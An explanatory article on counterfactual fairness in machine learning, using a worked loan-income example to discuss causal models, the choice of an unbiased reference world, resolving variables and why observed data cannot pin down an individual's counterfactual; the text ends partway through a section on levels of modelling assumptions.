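# Counterfactual fairness and the recovery of an unbiased world from biased data

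## Biased data, causal models and the idea of an unbiased world

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging predictions about people. A prediction meets it if the person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. The group characteristic whose influence counts as unfair is called the protected attribute. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for fields such as lending, hiring, insurance and policing, where institutions train statistical models on records of past treatment. If discrimination shaped the records, a model that reproduces them will also reproduce the discrimination. Some later methods try to reconstruct the data that a world without the discrimination would have produced, and then train or judge models on the reconstruction.

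Suppose that men's yearly incomes, in thousands, follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and that women's follow one with mean 40 and standard deviation 5. A woman who earns 45 applies for a loan. Her income is one standard deviation above the women's mean, so she earns more than about 84 percent of women. A man with the same income is half a standard deviation below the men's mean and earns less than about 69 percent of men. A lender who attributes the gap between the two distributions to discrimination would like to know what she would earn without it, but nobody has ever recorded that figure.

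### Where the unfairness gets in

In this example, men and women have different data-generating processes, meaning the rules that turn a person's circumstances into an income, a repayment or a bank's decision differ by group. The two curves alone are not enough to identify which rule differs, because different histories could produce the same pair. Employers may pay women less than men with the same schooling, or they may pay everyone on the same scale while schools turned girls away fifteen years earlier.

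Unfairness can be present in the features, the facts about applicants that a model takes as input, such as her recorded income of 45. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a paper on writing assumptions about bias as probabilistic programs, distinguishes historical bias from measurement bias. Under historical bias, she really does earn 45, which is less than she would have earned as a man. With measurement bias, she earns 50 but 45 is recorded in her file.

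Bias can also affect an outcome that is recorded accurately. Kusner and colleagues imagine that a prejudiced employer rejects a qualified applicant, who then has no wage and defaults on a loan. Although the record of the default is accurate, they refuse to treat default as a neutral basis for lending, because the protected attribute helped to cause it.

The recorded decision can also be unfair. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) describes a bank that scores applicants on income, debts and overdue payments and approves everyone above a threshold. If the applicant's sex also influences approvals in practice, the recorded decisions differ from the ones applicants deserved, which are unobserved and which the paper calls "desert decisions". A model trained to predict the recorded decisions learns the influence of sex as well as the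 scoring rule.

Wrong entries of this kind are called label bias when they occur at different rates in different groups. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from American health care, where a widely used algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same risk score. Favier and colleagues distinguish label bias from selection bias, in which the wrong people end up in the data. Their example of selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration trained a fraud model on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people report foreigners more readily than compatriots, fraud by Dutch nationals will be missing from the data. This last step is plausible,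 but Favier and colleagues do not claim to have established it.

Where the bias enters determines what better record-keeping can fix. A hospital can measure health directly instead of using cost as a proxy. But auditing loan files can't change a default that really happened, so that case requires reasoning about a world that never existed.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

Counterfactual reasoning about fairness usually starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) uses one with four variables: gender, education, salary and loan repayment. Gender affects education and salary, and education also affects salary. Education and salary are mediators, variables through which the protected attribute (gender) affects the outcome (repayment).

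Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that an arrow in a causal graph only allows for an influence, whose strength is estimated from the data, while a missing arrow means that there is assumed to be none. Missing arrows are therefore the stronger assumptions, and anyone who disputes a graph should look at them first.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. For the loan example, one could write:

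- education = f(sex, U₁)
- salary = g(sex, education, U₂)
- repayment = h(education, salary, U₃)

The letters f, g and h stand for functions that the analyst may or may not know. Leaving sex out of the last line means assuming that it affects repayment only through the two mediators. The U's are background terms, which stand for everything else about a person that, together with the direct causes, determines each variable's value. They resemble the error terms of an ordinary regression, but Pearl warns against equating the two. Regression errors are uncorrelated with the predictors by construction, whereas background terms are facts about people, such as rich parents or a chronic illness, and the facts that affect someone's education may well overlap with those that affect their salary.

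An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. Setting salary to 60 for everybody, written do(salary = 60), deletes the second line, keeps each person's education unchanged and recomputes repayment. This differs from looking up the people who already earn 60, who probably have more schooling than average and repay more often partly for that reason.

Setting someone's sex or race is a stranger intervention, and some critics deny that these attributes can be causes at all. Kusner and colleagues reply that it is shorthand for a bundle of narrower interventions, some of them feasible. For example, experimenters have randomised the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. This reply seems adequate as a defence of the concept, but the analyst must still decide which intervention is meant. Changing an applicant's sex from birth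 would also change her schooling, while changing the name on her application at thirty would not, so the two interventions may lead to quite different salaries.

### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same person had something been different. The standard recipe has three steps, which Pearl's school calls abduction, action and prediction. For the woman on 45 they need an equation for income, and one that reproduces both curves is

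income = m + s × U,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the person's own group, and U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among men and women alike.

1. Abduction infers the background term from what the lender observed: U = (45 − 40) / 5 = 1.
2. Action changes the group: m becomes 50 and s becomes 10, while U stays at 1.
3. Prediction recomputes the income: 50 + 10 × 1 = 60.

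Here the evidence determines U exactly. Often it does not, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over U, which makes the counterfactual a distribution too.

The answer of 60 depends on the equation being right. The equation keeps U the same, which assumes that she would hold the same rank among men as she holds among women (rank preservation). Other equations fit both curves equally well but give her a different income. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) state in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* that, in general, the recipe requires a known structural causal model and measurements without noise. In this example, if she really earns 46, then U is 1.2 and the answer is 62, so an error of one thousand in the file becomes an error of two thousand in the answer.

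### The definition of counterfactual fairness

Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, U the background terms and Ŷ the prediction. Write Ŷ(a, U) for the prediction that a person with background U receives when the group is set to a. Kusner and colleagues call the predictor counterfactually fair if, for all features x, all groups a and a′ and all possible predictions y,

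P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The equation requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution whether it is computed with her own group or with the other. Both predictions use what her actual features and group imply about her background. Both sides of the equation condition on her actual group a, so it compares her with herself, not with a man who happens to earn 45.

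Given the equation above, a lender who scores applicants by income violates the definition, because the woman's score would be based on an income of 45 in one case and 60 in the other. Deleting sex from the application form does not remove the violation. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance, in which aggressive drivers cause accidents and like red cars, while members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer who prices by colour alone overcharges that race. In a linear version of the example, an insurer who uses both colour and race can separate the preference for red associated with race from aggression, so the prices are counterfactually fair. A model may therefore need the protected attribute as an input to cancel its influence.

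A score that depends only on U satisfies the definition, as does any function of variables that the protected attribute does not cause, directly or through mediators. Under a score based only on U, the woman on 45 ranks level with a man on 60 and well above a man on 45, whose U is −0.5. The definition does not require accuracy, so a lender who gave everyone the same score would satisfy it. It does rule out a predictor that favours half of a group and penalises the other half by the same amount, which an average could hide because the two effects cancel out.

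A counterfactual changes a person's group under the world's existing rules, whereas an unbiased world changes the rules and leaves her group as it is. *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) defines an unbiased world, called the "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, as one in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. A person and her counterfactual twin would have identical features in the FiND world, so a model that uses those features treats them alike, as counterfactual fairness requires. Which group's rules should apply to everyone is a separate and partly moral choice.

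### What data can settle

In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) distinguish statistical inference, which concerns how to learn from data, from identification, which concerns what can be learned from data at all. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for the quantity. If two such models give different values, a larger sample will not show which is correct, because both imply the same distribution of observed data.

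The average income that women would have under the men's rule is identifiable if nothing in the graph causes sex and the background terms U have the same distribution in both groups. The average of f(male, U) over everybody then equals its average over men, which is men's recorded mean, 50, so the calculation doesn't require knowing f. But if the data covered only loan applicants, and women applied only when unusually well qualified, the distribution of U would differ between the groups and the argument would fail.

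Lending also provides an example where identification fails. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that a bank cannot know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If the bank approves 60 percent of applicants and 90 percent of those repay, the repayment rate among all applicants is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × q, where q is the rate among the refused. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 54 and 94 percent, and the bank's files cannot narrow it further. This is called partial identification, because data and assumptions confine the quantity to a range. A further assumption can reduce the range to a single value. If refusals had nothing to do with the ability to repay, the overall rate is 90 percent; if every refused applicant would have defaulted, it is 54 percent. The bank's files could not refute either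 assumption. Lee and colleagues warn particularly against assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted, because this does the most harm to groups that banks have refused in the past.

### Good fit to the wrong world

Analysts normally choose between models by testing them on held-back records, but that test is of little use here. Suppose a lender predicts the same income for every woman. On the recorded data, 40,000 gives the smallest average squared error. If women in the unbiased world would have men's incomes, that prediction is too low by 10,000 on average, and testing on held-back records will never reveal this.

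Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. The model that also used race and sex had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.873, and the same model without them 0.894. Two models built to be counterfactually fair had larger errors, 0.918 and 0.929. But Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias the first-year grades themselves, so these errors measure how closely each model predicts biased grades. There are no unbiased grades to test the models against. The researchers' check of fairness has a related limit, because they simulated the counterfactual students from a causal model they assumed to be true.

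In a simulation, the unbiased data exist. Favier and colleagues cite experiments by Wick and others, who built a fair artificial dataset, corrupted it with label and selection bias, and trained models on the corrupted version. In some cases, a model trained under a fairness constraint predicted the original, fair data more accurately than an unconstrained one. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy can therefore come from measuring accuracy against the biased data. Not every constraint will help, however. Favier and colleagues note that in the health-care case a correction has to change the labels of the right patients, and that equalising the totals between groups could move the data further from the truth.

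Outside a simulation, researchers can sample the observed distribution, which Favier and colleagues write as P_D, but not the unbiased distribution P. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of structural equations agree with the same P_D. Experiments would not always settle which set is right. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, describes two models that no experiment could tell apart, even though the choice between them affects whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. For the woman on 45, the records contain two bell curves and her place on one of them. What must a lender assume to infer the income she would have had, and how far off is the answer if that assumption is false?

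## Which unbiased world is to be recovered

To work out what the woman on 45 would earn without discrimination, we first have to decide what a world without discrimination is like. If everyone there earned by the men's rule, she would earn 60. If everyone earned by the women's rule, she would stay at 45 and the man on 60 would drop to 45 too. If discrimination moved money from women to men, the two groups' incomes might meet halfway. A lender who thinks part of the gap comes from choices women were free to make would remove only the rest.

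These incomes are different quantities, and data that identify one may not identify another, so the lender has to pick one before asking what can be learned from the data. That choice depends on the moral question of which differences between men and women count as unfair, and more loan files would not help answer it.

A lender could also decide to accept the files as they are. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) draws on Wachter and co-authors' distinction between formal and substantive equality in European non-discrimination law. Formal equality treats the present state of society as neutral, so a model is fair if its error rates, measured against recorded outcomes, are the same in each group. Substantive equality assumes that discrimination helped produce the present state, and aims to correct for it. Only a lender pursuing substantive equality needs to recover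 an unbiased world.

### A world in which sex has no effect

In the FiND world of Bothmann and colleagues, the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. On the loan graph, deleting every arrow that starts at sex and leads directly or indirectly to repayment produces this world. Sex stays in the graph, and so does anything it does not influence, such as age. The woman's sex is unchanged, but her schooling, income and repayment no longer depend on it.

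The argument for this world goes back to Aristotle, for whom fairness meant treating equals equally and unequals unequally. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) applies the idea to credit, where two applicants are equals if they would have the same chance of repaying in the FiND world.

An applicant's predicted chance of repaying a loan can be very different in the FiND world and the real world. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues invent an applicant called Amina, whose predicted chance of repaying a mortgage is 0.30 in the real world and 0.97 in the FiND world. They call the difference, −0.67, her privilege score. If the bank lends to her because of the 0.97, she will still repay or default in the real world, where her predicted chance of repaying is 0.30. A bank that bases its decisions on the FiND world therefore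 bears part of the cost of discrimination it may not have committed. People will disagree about whether that is right, and the estimate of 0.97 can't settle the question.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) show in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that several tests of fairness between groups, which normally conflict, all hold in a world without any effect of sex. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default, among men and women alike. If 90 percent of men and 70 percent of women would repay, then 97 percent of the approved men will repay, but only 90 percent of the approved women. When repayment rates differ between groups, the lender cannot equalise both its error rates and the repayment rates among approved applicants unless its predictions are perfect. The conflict disappears if the same share of each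 group would repay.

Leininger and colleagues justify equal repayment rates by assuming that discrimination and faulty data collection explain all of the recorded difference. They also assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. Removing the effect of sex does not equalize the rates in every dataset, because the women who apply for loans may be unusually well qualified.

### Comparing a person with her twin

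Counterfactual fairness requires the woman earning 45 to receive the same prediction as her twin, the man earning 60, but it doesn't specify what that prediction should be. Suppose a lender predicts income from the background term U alone and, like Kusner and colleagues, chooses the function of U that best fits the recorded outcomes. If the files hold equal numbers of men and women, half of the people with U = 1 are men earning 60 and half are women earning 45, so the best prediction for all of them is 52.5. If four fifths of the files belong to men, it is 57. Both predictions are counterfactually fair, and so is 60, the woman's income in a FiND world set at men's level. Under this procedure, the level depends on the mix of people in the sample, and nobody has chosen it on moral grounds.

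In the FiND world, the equality is between different people. Two applicants should be treated the same if they have the same chance of repaying there, and differently if they don't. The lender who gives everyone the same score is counterfactually fair but fails this test, because he ignores differences in their chances of repaying. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker also point out that the decision about a person may differ between the real world and the reconstructed one. They find this difference useful because it shows whom discrimination has hurt most.

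### Men's level, women's level or something between

Deleting the arrows from sex leaves one rule for everybody, but does not determine which rule. The group whose distributions set the standard is called the reference group. The woman who earns 45 would earn 60 if men were the reference group, and would still earn 45 if women were. If the standard were halfway between the two, incomes would have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 7.5, and she would earn 52.5.

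Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker consider all such choices equally valid in terms of fairness, because each removes the effect of gender. In their experiments, switching between the male and female reference groups mainly shifted the overall level of the predictions. The larger group can be the better reference statistically, because its distributions are easier to estimate.

A shift in level matters a good deal to a lender with a fixed threshold. If applicants need an income of 50, half of the men and about 2 percent of the women qualify on the recorded figures. Men and women qualify at the same rate in all three unbiased worlds, but that rate is half at men's level, about a quarter at the halfway level, and about 2 percent at women's level. A lender with a fixed number of loans who serves the highest incomes first would choose the same people in all three worlds.

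The choice of level can even change the order of applicants when the lender uses more than one feature. Suppose he adds income and savings, and sex does not influence savings. The woman who earns 45 has no savings, while a second woman earns 40 and has saved 7. At women's level the second woman is ahead, by 47 to 45. At men's level her income becomes 50 and her total 57, while the first woman's total becomes 60. Men's incomes are more spread out, so the gap between the two women's incomes grows from 5 to 10, which is more than the second woman's savings. The two levels are "equally valid" in that both make the groups equal, but the choice between them can still favour one woman over another.

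### Influences that may remain

So far every influence of sex has counted as unfair. The standard counterexample is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. In a hypothetical university with two departments, one admits 60 percent of its applicants and the other 20 percent, regardless of sex. If 60 percent of men but only 37.5 percent of women apply to the first, the university admits 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women, as Berkeley did.

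Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way that the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. If department choice is resolving, the unbiased world keeps each woman's choice as it is, and 35 percent of women get in. If it is not, women in the unbiased world choose departments as men do, and 44 percent get in. Plečko and Meinshausen would leave the choice unadjusted because, they argue, everybody is free to make it. Anyone who thinks that schools steered girls away from mathematics will reject that argument, and the admissions figures cannot settle the disagreement because they are the same in either case.

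A variable can also be resolving for one purpose but not another. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that physical strength may be a fair criterion when hiring for heavy work, but perhaps not when recruiting students for an athletics programme.

Kilbertus and colleagues say that a prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If there are no resolving variables, avoiding unresolved discrimination rules out every path, as in the strict FiND world. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the attribute may affect the prediction only through that outcome, such as whether the person repays a loan.

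The general approach is to judge each path separately. The influence that travels along one path is called a path-specific effect. In the loan graph, sex can affect repayment through salary alone, through education alone, or through education and then salary. Declaring education a resolving variable means accepting both paths that pass through it. Someone might instead accept that schooling helps people manage debt but object to the salaries that employers attach to degrees. They would then accept the path through education alone and reject the one through education and then salary. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that a full treatment would go path by path, but call this tedious in practice.

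Whether education is treated as a resolving variable can make a large difference in the income example. Suppose that men earn 10 thousand more than women on average, and that 4 thousand of this gap comes from differences in schooling and 6 thousand from lower pay for the same schooling. Women in the unbiased world then earn 46 thousand on average if education is a resolving variable and 50 thousand if it is not.

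The bank that turned Amina down could use the same device in its defence. In the story, it argues that her low score reflects her field of study and lack of a leadership role, and that this career path is a legitimate ground for judging credit risk. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues split her privilege score into parts and find a gender effect that the career path does not explain. That effect would support her complaint even if a court accepted the bank's argument.

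Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker do not want to make such exceptions. They argue that many laws forbid discrimination on a protected attribute whatever route the effect takes. Leininger and colleagues note, though, that the FiND proposal has a version for people who consider some paths admissible. Counterfactual fairness needs a similar amendment to allow such paths. An admissions score that depends on department violates the original definition, because a woman's counterfactual twin might have applied to a different department. Kusner and colleagues mention path-specific variants for such cases.

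### Two premises with one name

Some researchers describe the unbiased world without a causal graph, by stating which variables are independent in it. Favier and colleagues consider two such premises. Under statistical parity, the outcome is independent of group, so the same share of each group has the good outcome. Under the other premise, the outcome is independent of group given a person's other features, so two people who share those features have the same chance of the good outcome whatever their group.

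The invented version of Berkeley satisfies the rival premise, since men and women who apply to the same department have equal chances, but it violates statistical parity. Favier and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, in which men like football exactly as much as women like volleyball, so equal shares of men and women are sports enthusiasts although their tastes differ. There are also intermediate premises, under which Y is independent of A given some chosen subset of the features. This subset is much like a set of resolving variables, but it implies no causal claim.

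Independence given income means that the woman with an income of 45 should have the same chance of a loan as a man with the same income. That is reasonable if her income is fair and only the bank's past decisions were biased. If discrimination lowered her income, the supposedly fair world would still include the effect of that discrimination.

Favier and colleagues call independence given the features "We're All Equal". The phrase comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), where it has a different meaning. That paper separates the qualities a decision-maker would like to know, such as an applicant's grit, from the available measurements, such as a score on a grit questionnaire. Its "We're All Equal" axiom is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true qualities. The competing axiom, "what you see is what you get",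 is that the measurements reflect the true qualities accurately.

Leininger and colleagues translate the axiom as independence of Y and A, which Favier and colleagues call statistical parity. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) likewise uses the name for groups that are identical in the true target, for example in the grades that students would have received without discrimination. Readers have to check which premise the phrase refers to, because the Berkeley example satisfies only one of them.

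Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of their axiom. A college may believe that the groups are alike, or it may think that they differ for reasons outside the applicants' control and decide to treat them as alike. The mathematics is the same, but evidence of a real difference would refute the belief and not the policy. They also borrow Roemer's suggestion that such disagreements are about the age until which society should level the playing field, after which people are responsible for their own choices. In the loan example, a lender who thinks levelling should continue until people finish school will not treat education as a resolving variable, while one who thinks it should stop before school begins holds people responsible for the schooling they chose and may treat education as resolving.

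### The objection to changing someone's race or sex

Counterfactual fairness assumes that we can ask what would have happened to a person had their sex been different. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, repeats a thought experiment by Kilbertus in which an employer rejects a pregnant woman. It is hard to say whether she should be compared with someone born male, someone the employer merely takes for a man, or a pregnant man.

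The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticised counterfactual tests for discrimination in a 2019 law review article. As Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) report in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, she objects to comparing a woman with men who have the same salary and savings, because that changes her sex while holding fixed what her sex has influenced. Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that structural equations avoid this mistake. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. The equations produce a male twin with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and the researchers then look at how the bank treats men who resemble the twin.

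This reply is effective against the complaint about holding things fixed, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a more basic one. A causal graph is modular, meaning that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. An arrow from sex to department choice therefore implies that sex is separate from its influence on department choice and would keep its meaning without that influence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue instead that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, much as moving diagonally is part of being a bishop in chess and not a result of it.

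In defense of causal models, Silva quotes a remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that either affects anyone's SAT score. This remark about motives does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who think causal models miss too much of what makes discrimination wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues instead propose intervening on proxies for the attribute, such as a name or the language spoken at home, and requiring that the prediction stay the same when the proxy changes. Such interventions are easy to define, but their goal is more modest. A bank that ignored applicants' names would pass the test on names while still relying on incomes that discrimination had lowered.

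Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker leave sex unchanged and alter only the mediators and the outcome, so nobody has to imagine a woman as a man. They replace a woman's income with the income at the same rank among men, and adjust the other variables, up to and including repayment, in the same way. An employer could pay women on the men's scale, so for income this seems to answer the complaint that the intervention is ill-defined.

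This approach works less well for pregnancy, a mediator that sex influences and that in turn influences earnings. Giving women the men's distribution of pregnancy produces a world in which nobody is pregnant, and giving men the women's distribution produces one in which some men are pregnant. A sensible analyst would leave pregnancy unchanged, treating it either as a resolving variable or as part of what distinguishes the sexes. But this requires drawing a line between sex and its effects, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that analysts who use causal graphs draw that line without arguing for it. Career breaks and part-time work raise the same difficulty less visibly, as does neighbourhood when the attribute is race.

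The reply still requires modularity, since it changes how income depends on sex but keeps the link from income to repayment found in men's records. It therefore avoids the objection to changing a person's sex, but not the objection to separating sex from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would instead ask how the social meaning of a group would change if the features that make it up were different. That may be a better way to describe a world in which women earn what men earn. Under either description, a lender can compute incomes in such a world once he has a list of variables to adjust. But to defend the list, he needs a view of what sex or race is, which the loan files do not contain.

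## Why observed data alone do not determine the counterfactual

Suppose the lender has settled the moral questions by taking men as the reference group and treating no variable as resolving. He now wants to know what the woman who earns 45 would earn as a man. The answer of 60 came from one of many equations that fit his files equally well, so he cannot find out whether it is right by studying the files more closely.

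### Two models of the same incomes

Two models are enough to prove this. In both, a woman earns 40 + 5U, where the background term U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among women and men alike. The models differ in what a man with the same background earns:

- in the first model, 50 + 10U
- in the second model, 50 − 10U

The normal curve is symmetric around 0, so −U has the same distribution as U. In both models, therefore, men's incomes have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and women's have mean 40 and standard deviation 5. If the models also agree on the share of women among applicants, they assign the same probability to any set of files the lender could collect.

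The woman who earns 45 has U = 1 in both models. As a man, she would earn 50 + 10 = 60 in the first and 50 − 10 = 40 in the second. The two models imply the same observable data but different incomes for her as a man, so her counterfactual income is not identifiable from those data.

The difference matters to a lender who requires an income of 50 under the men's rule. Women who now earn more than 40 qualify in the first model, while those who now earn less than 40 qualify in the second. Half of the women qualify in each model, but no woman qualifies in both.

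The second model is hard to believe, because whatever raises a woman's pay would have to lower a man's. But the lender's disbelief comes from what he knows about jobs and not from his files, and there are less extreme models that he might well believe. Perhaps men's jobs reward some of the same traits as women's jobs and some different ones. We can write a man's income as

50 + 10 × (ρU + √(1 − ρ²) V),

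where V is a second background term, independent of U and with the same distribution, and ρ is the correlation between what a person would earn as a woman and as a man. Men's incomes have the same curve for every ρ from −1 to 1. For the woman on 45, the model gives a distribution of male incomes with mean 50 + 10ρ and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.5, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation about 8.7. Silva uses the same family of models in general form, and ρ is the one parameter in it that the data leave open.

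The lender does not know the coupling, the rule that pairs each income in the women's distribution with one or more incomes in the men's. The first model pairs the best-paid women with the best-paid men, and the second pairs them with the worst-paid. Another coupling adds 30 percentage points to every woman's rank and starts again from zero after 100. The woman who earns 45, at the 84th percentile, would then land at the 14th percentile of men and earn about 39, while the men's distribution stayed the same. Under other shifts, she could earn anything that a man earns. The assumption of rank preservation selects the first model.

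Recording more about each person can reduce the disagreement without eliminating it. Suppose the lender compares only people of the same age, and women of her age earn 44 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while men of that age earn 58 with a standard deviation of 2. The two kinds of coupling then give her counterfactual incomes of 60 and 56, instead of 60 and 40. They would give the same income only if age and the other recorded facts fully determined income.

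### Why an experiment would not help

Researchers often run an experiment when existing records cannot distinguish between two explanations. For example, an employer could assign newly hired women at random to the women's pay scale or the men's. Those on the women's scale would earn 40 on average and those on the men's scale 50, so the employer would learn that the men's scale adds 10 on average. But the employer would observe each woman's pay on only one scale. The employer could switch her to the other scale a year later, but would then have to assume that neither she nor her job had changed.

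*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example from medicine, where random assignment is easier to imagine. Patients receive a random dose between 0 and 10. Their average health score is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, and individuals vary around these averages. Alice received 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. If she would be equally far below average at any dose, a dose of 6 would have given her a score of 6.9. If patients who do badly on low doses do well on high ones, and vice versa, she would have scored 12.6. Both models predict the same trial results. In the second model, a higher dose improves health on average but harms some of the patients who were doing well.

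Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, show that the same average effect can result from very different effects on individuals. In their example, a treatment raises survival from 40 to 60 percent in two groups of patients. It saves 20 percent of the first group and harms nobody, while in the second group it saves 50 percent and kills 30 percent. Most people would want to know which group they were in before taking the treatment, but even a perfect trial would find the same two survival rates in both groups.

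### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl arranges causal questions in three levels. Association concerns what one observed fact suggests about another, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed something, such as what the average income would be if an employer moved everybody to the men's pay scale. The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened if something had been different in a case that has already turned out one way, such as that of the woman who earns 45.

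Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Models that match at a lower level do not in general match at a higher one, a result known as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem and restated in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025). The two income models imply the same associations and, if we read each equation as a pay scale, the same effects of interventions, but they imply different counterfactuals.

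Wu and Wang offer a practical way to tell which level a question belongs to. A question belongs to the second level if its answer depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each condition taken separately, and to the third if its answer depends on how outcomes under different conditions are related or on one person's outcome. By this test, counterfactual fairness belongs to the third level. A weaker requirement, that the approval rate would be the same if everybody were male as if everybody were female, belongs to the second.

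The income example contains questions of both kinds:

| Question about the women in the files | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average income under the men's rule | 50 | 50 |
| Share who would earn more than 50 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Share who would earn less than they do now | 2 percent | 25 percent |
| Income of the woman on 45 | 60 | 40 |

The lender can answer the first two questions without a coupling, but not the last two. The first two are enough for some purposes. For example, a regulator who wants to know how much discrimination harms women on average needs only the difference between the group means. But Kusner and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts an average as proof of fairness because they believe it hides no offsetting gains and losses is implicitly making a counterfactual claim.

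The statistician Philip Dawid concluded in 2000 that researchers should avoid such claims altogether. De Lara recounts that Dawid called counterfactuals that no experiment could refute "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. De Lara agrees that the choice of coupling is arbitrary and unfalsifiable, but thinks that fairness to individuals cannot be defined without it. He proposes estimating each group's distribution from data and then choosing the coupling openly, as a separate step. This seems more useful to a lender who must decide on the individual application of the woman on 45, because a scheme like De Lara's would at least require him to state his ρ.

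### What the group averages assume

Even the answers that need no coupling depend on the assumption that women under the men's rule would have the same distribution of incomes as the men in the files. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. Random assignment guarantees it in a trial, but confounding (a shared cause of the protected attribute and income) or selection bias can make it fail in ordinary records.

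Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that ignorability usually fails in the data that fairness researchers use. They accept it as a rough approximation for birth sex in a whole population. But a file of law-school applicants contains only people who finished college, took the entrance test and applied. For ignorability to hold, the men in the file, if they had been born female, would still have had to do all of this and get the same grades as the women who applied. In the 1950s, many such men would not have gone to college if they had been born female.

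Their most troubling example is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who has the disability and still applies to law school is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding applicant without it. A model that assumes ignorability gives disabled applicants, as a group, the grades of ordinary applicants, so it treats her as an average candidate. Silva replies that if the model assumes the disability never improves anyone's grades, a counterfactually fair predictor will rank her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades.

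That ranking allows a tie, however, and in the worst case she gets one. If only exceptional disabled people apply, the two groups of applicants may have identical grades. A model that assumes ignorability and keeps everyone's rank will then make no correction. The example therefore still counts against ignorability, but not against the definition of counterfactual fairness, which refers to her true counterfactual grades.

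### How much to assume

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair predictor and number them as levels, by the strength of the assumptions each requires. These levels are unrelated to Pearl's.

Level 1 uses only recorded facts that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. A lender who scores applicants by age alone is counterfactually fair to the woman earning 45 whichever income model is true, because she would be the same age as a man. He needs to know which variables sex affects but not how it affects them, so the coupling does not matter. However, he must discard income, education and almost everything else that helps to predict repayment. In the law-school study, no predictors were left, because Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had influenced even the college grades and entrance-test scores.

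Level 2 introduces an unobserved cause and infers it from the records. For the law students, the researchers assumed that a student's "knowledge" affects both sets of grades and the test score. They also assumed that race and sex affect all three results but not knowledge. They gave each relationship a specific mathematical form, estimated a distribution of knowledge for each student, and used only that estimate to predict first-year grades.

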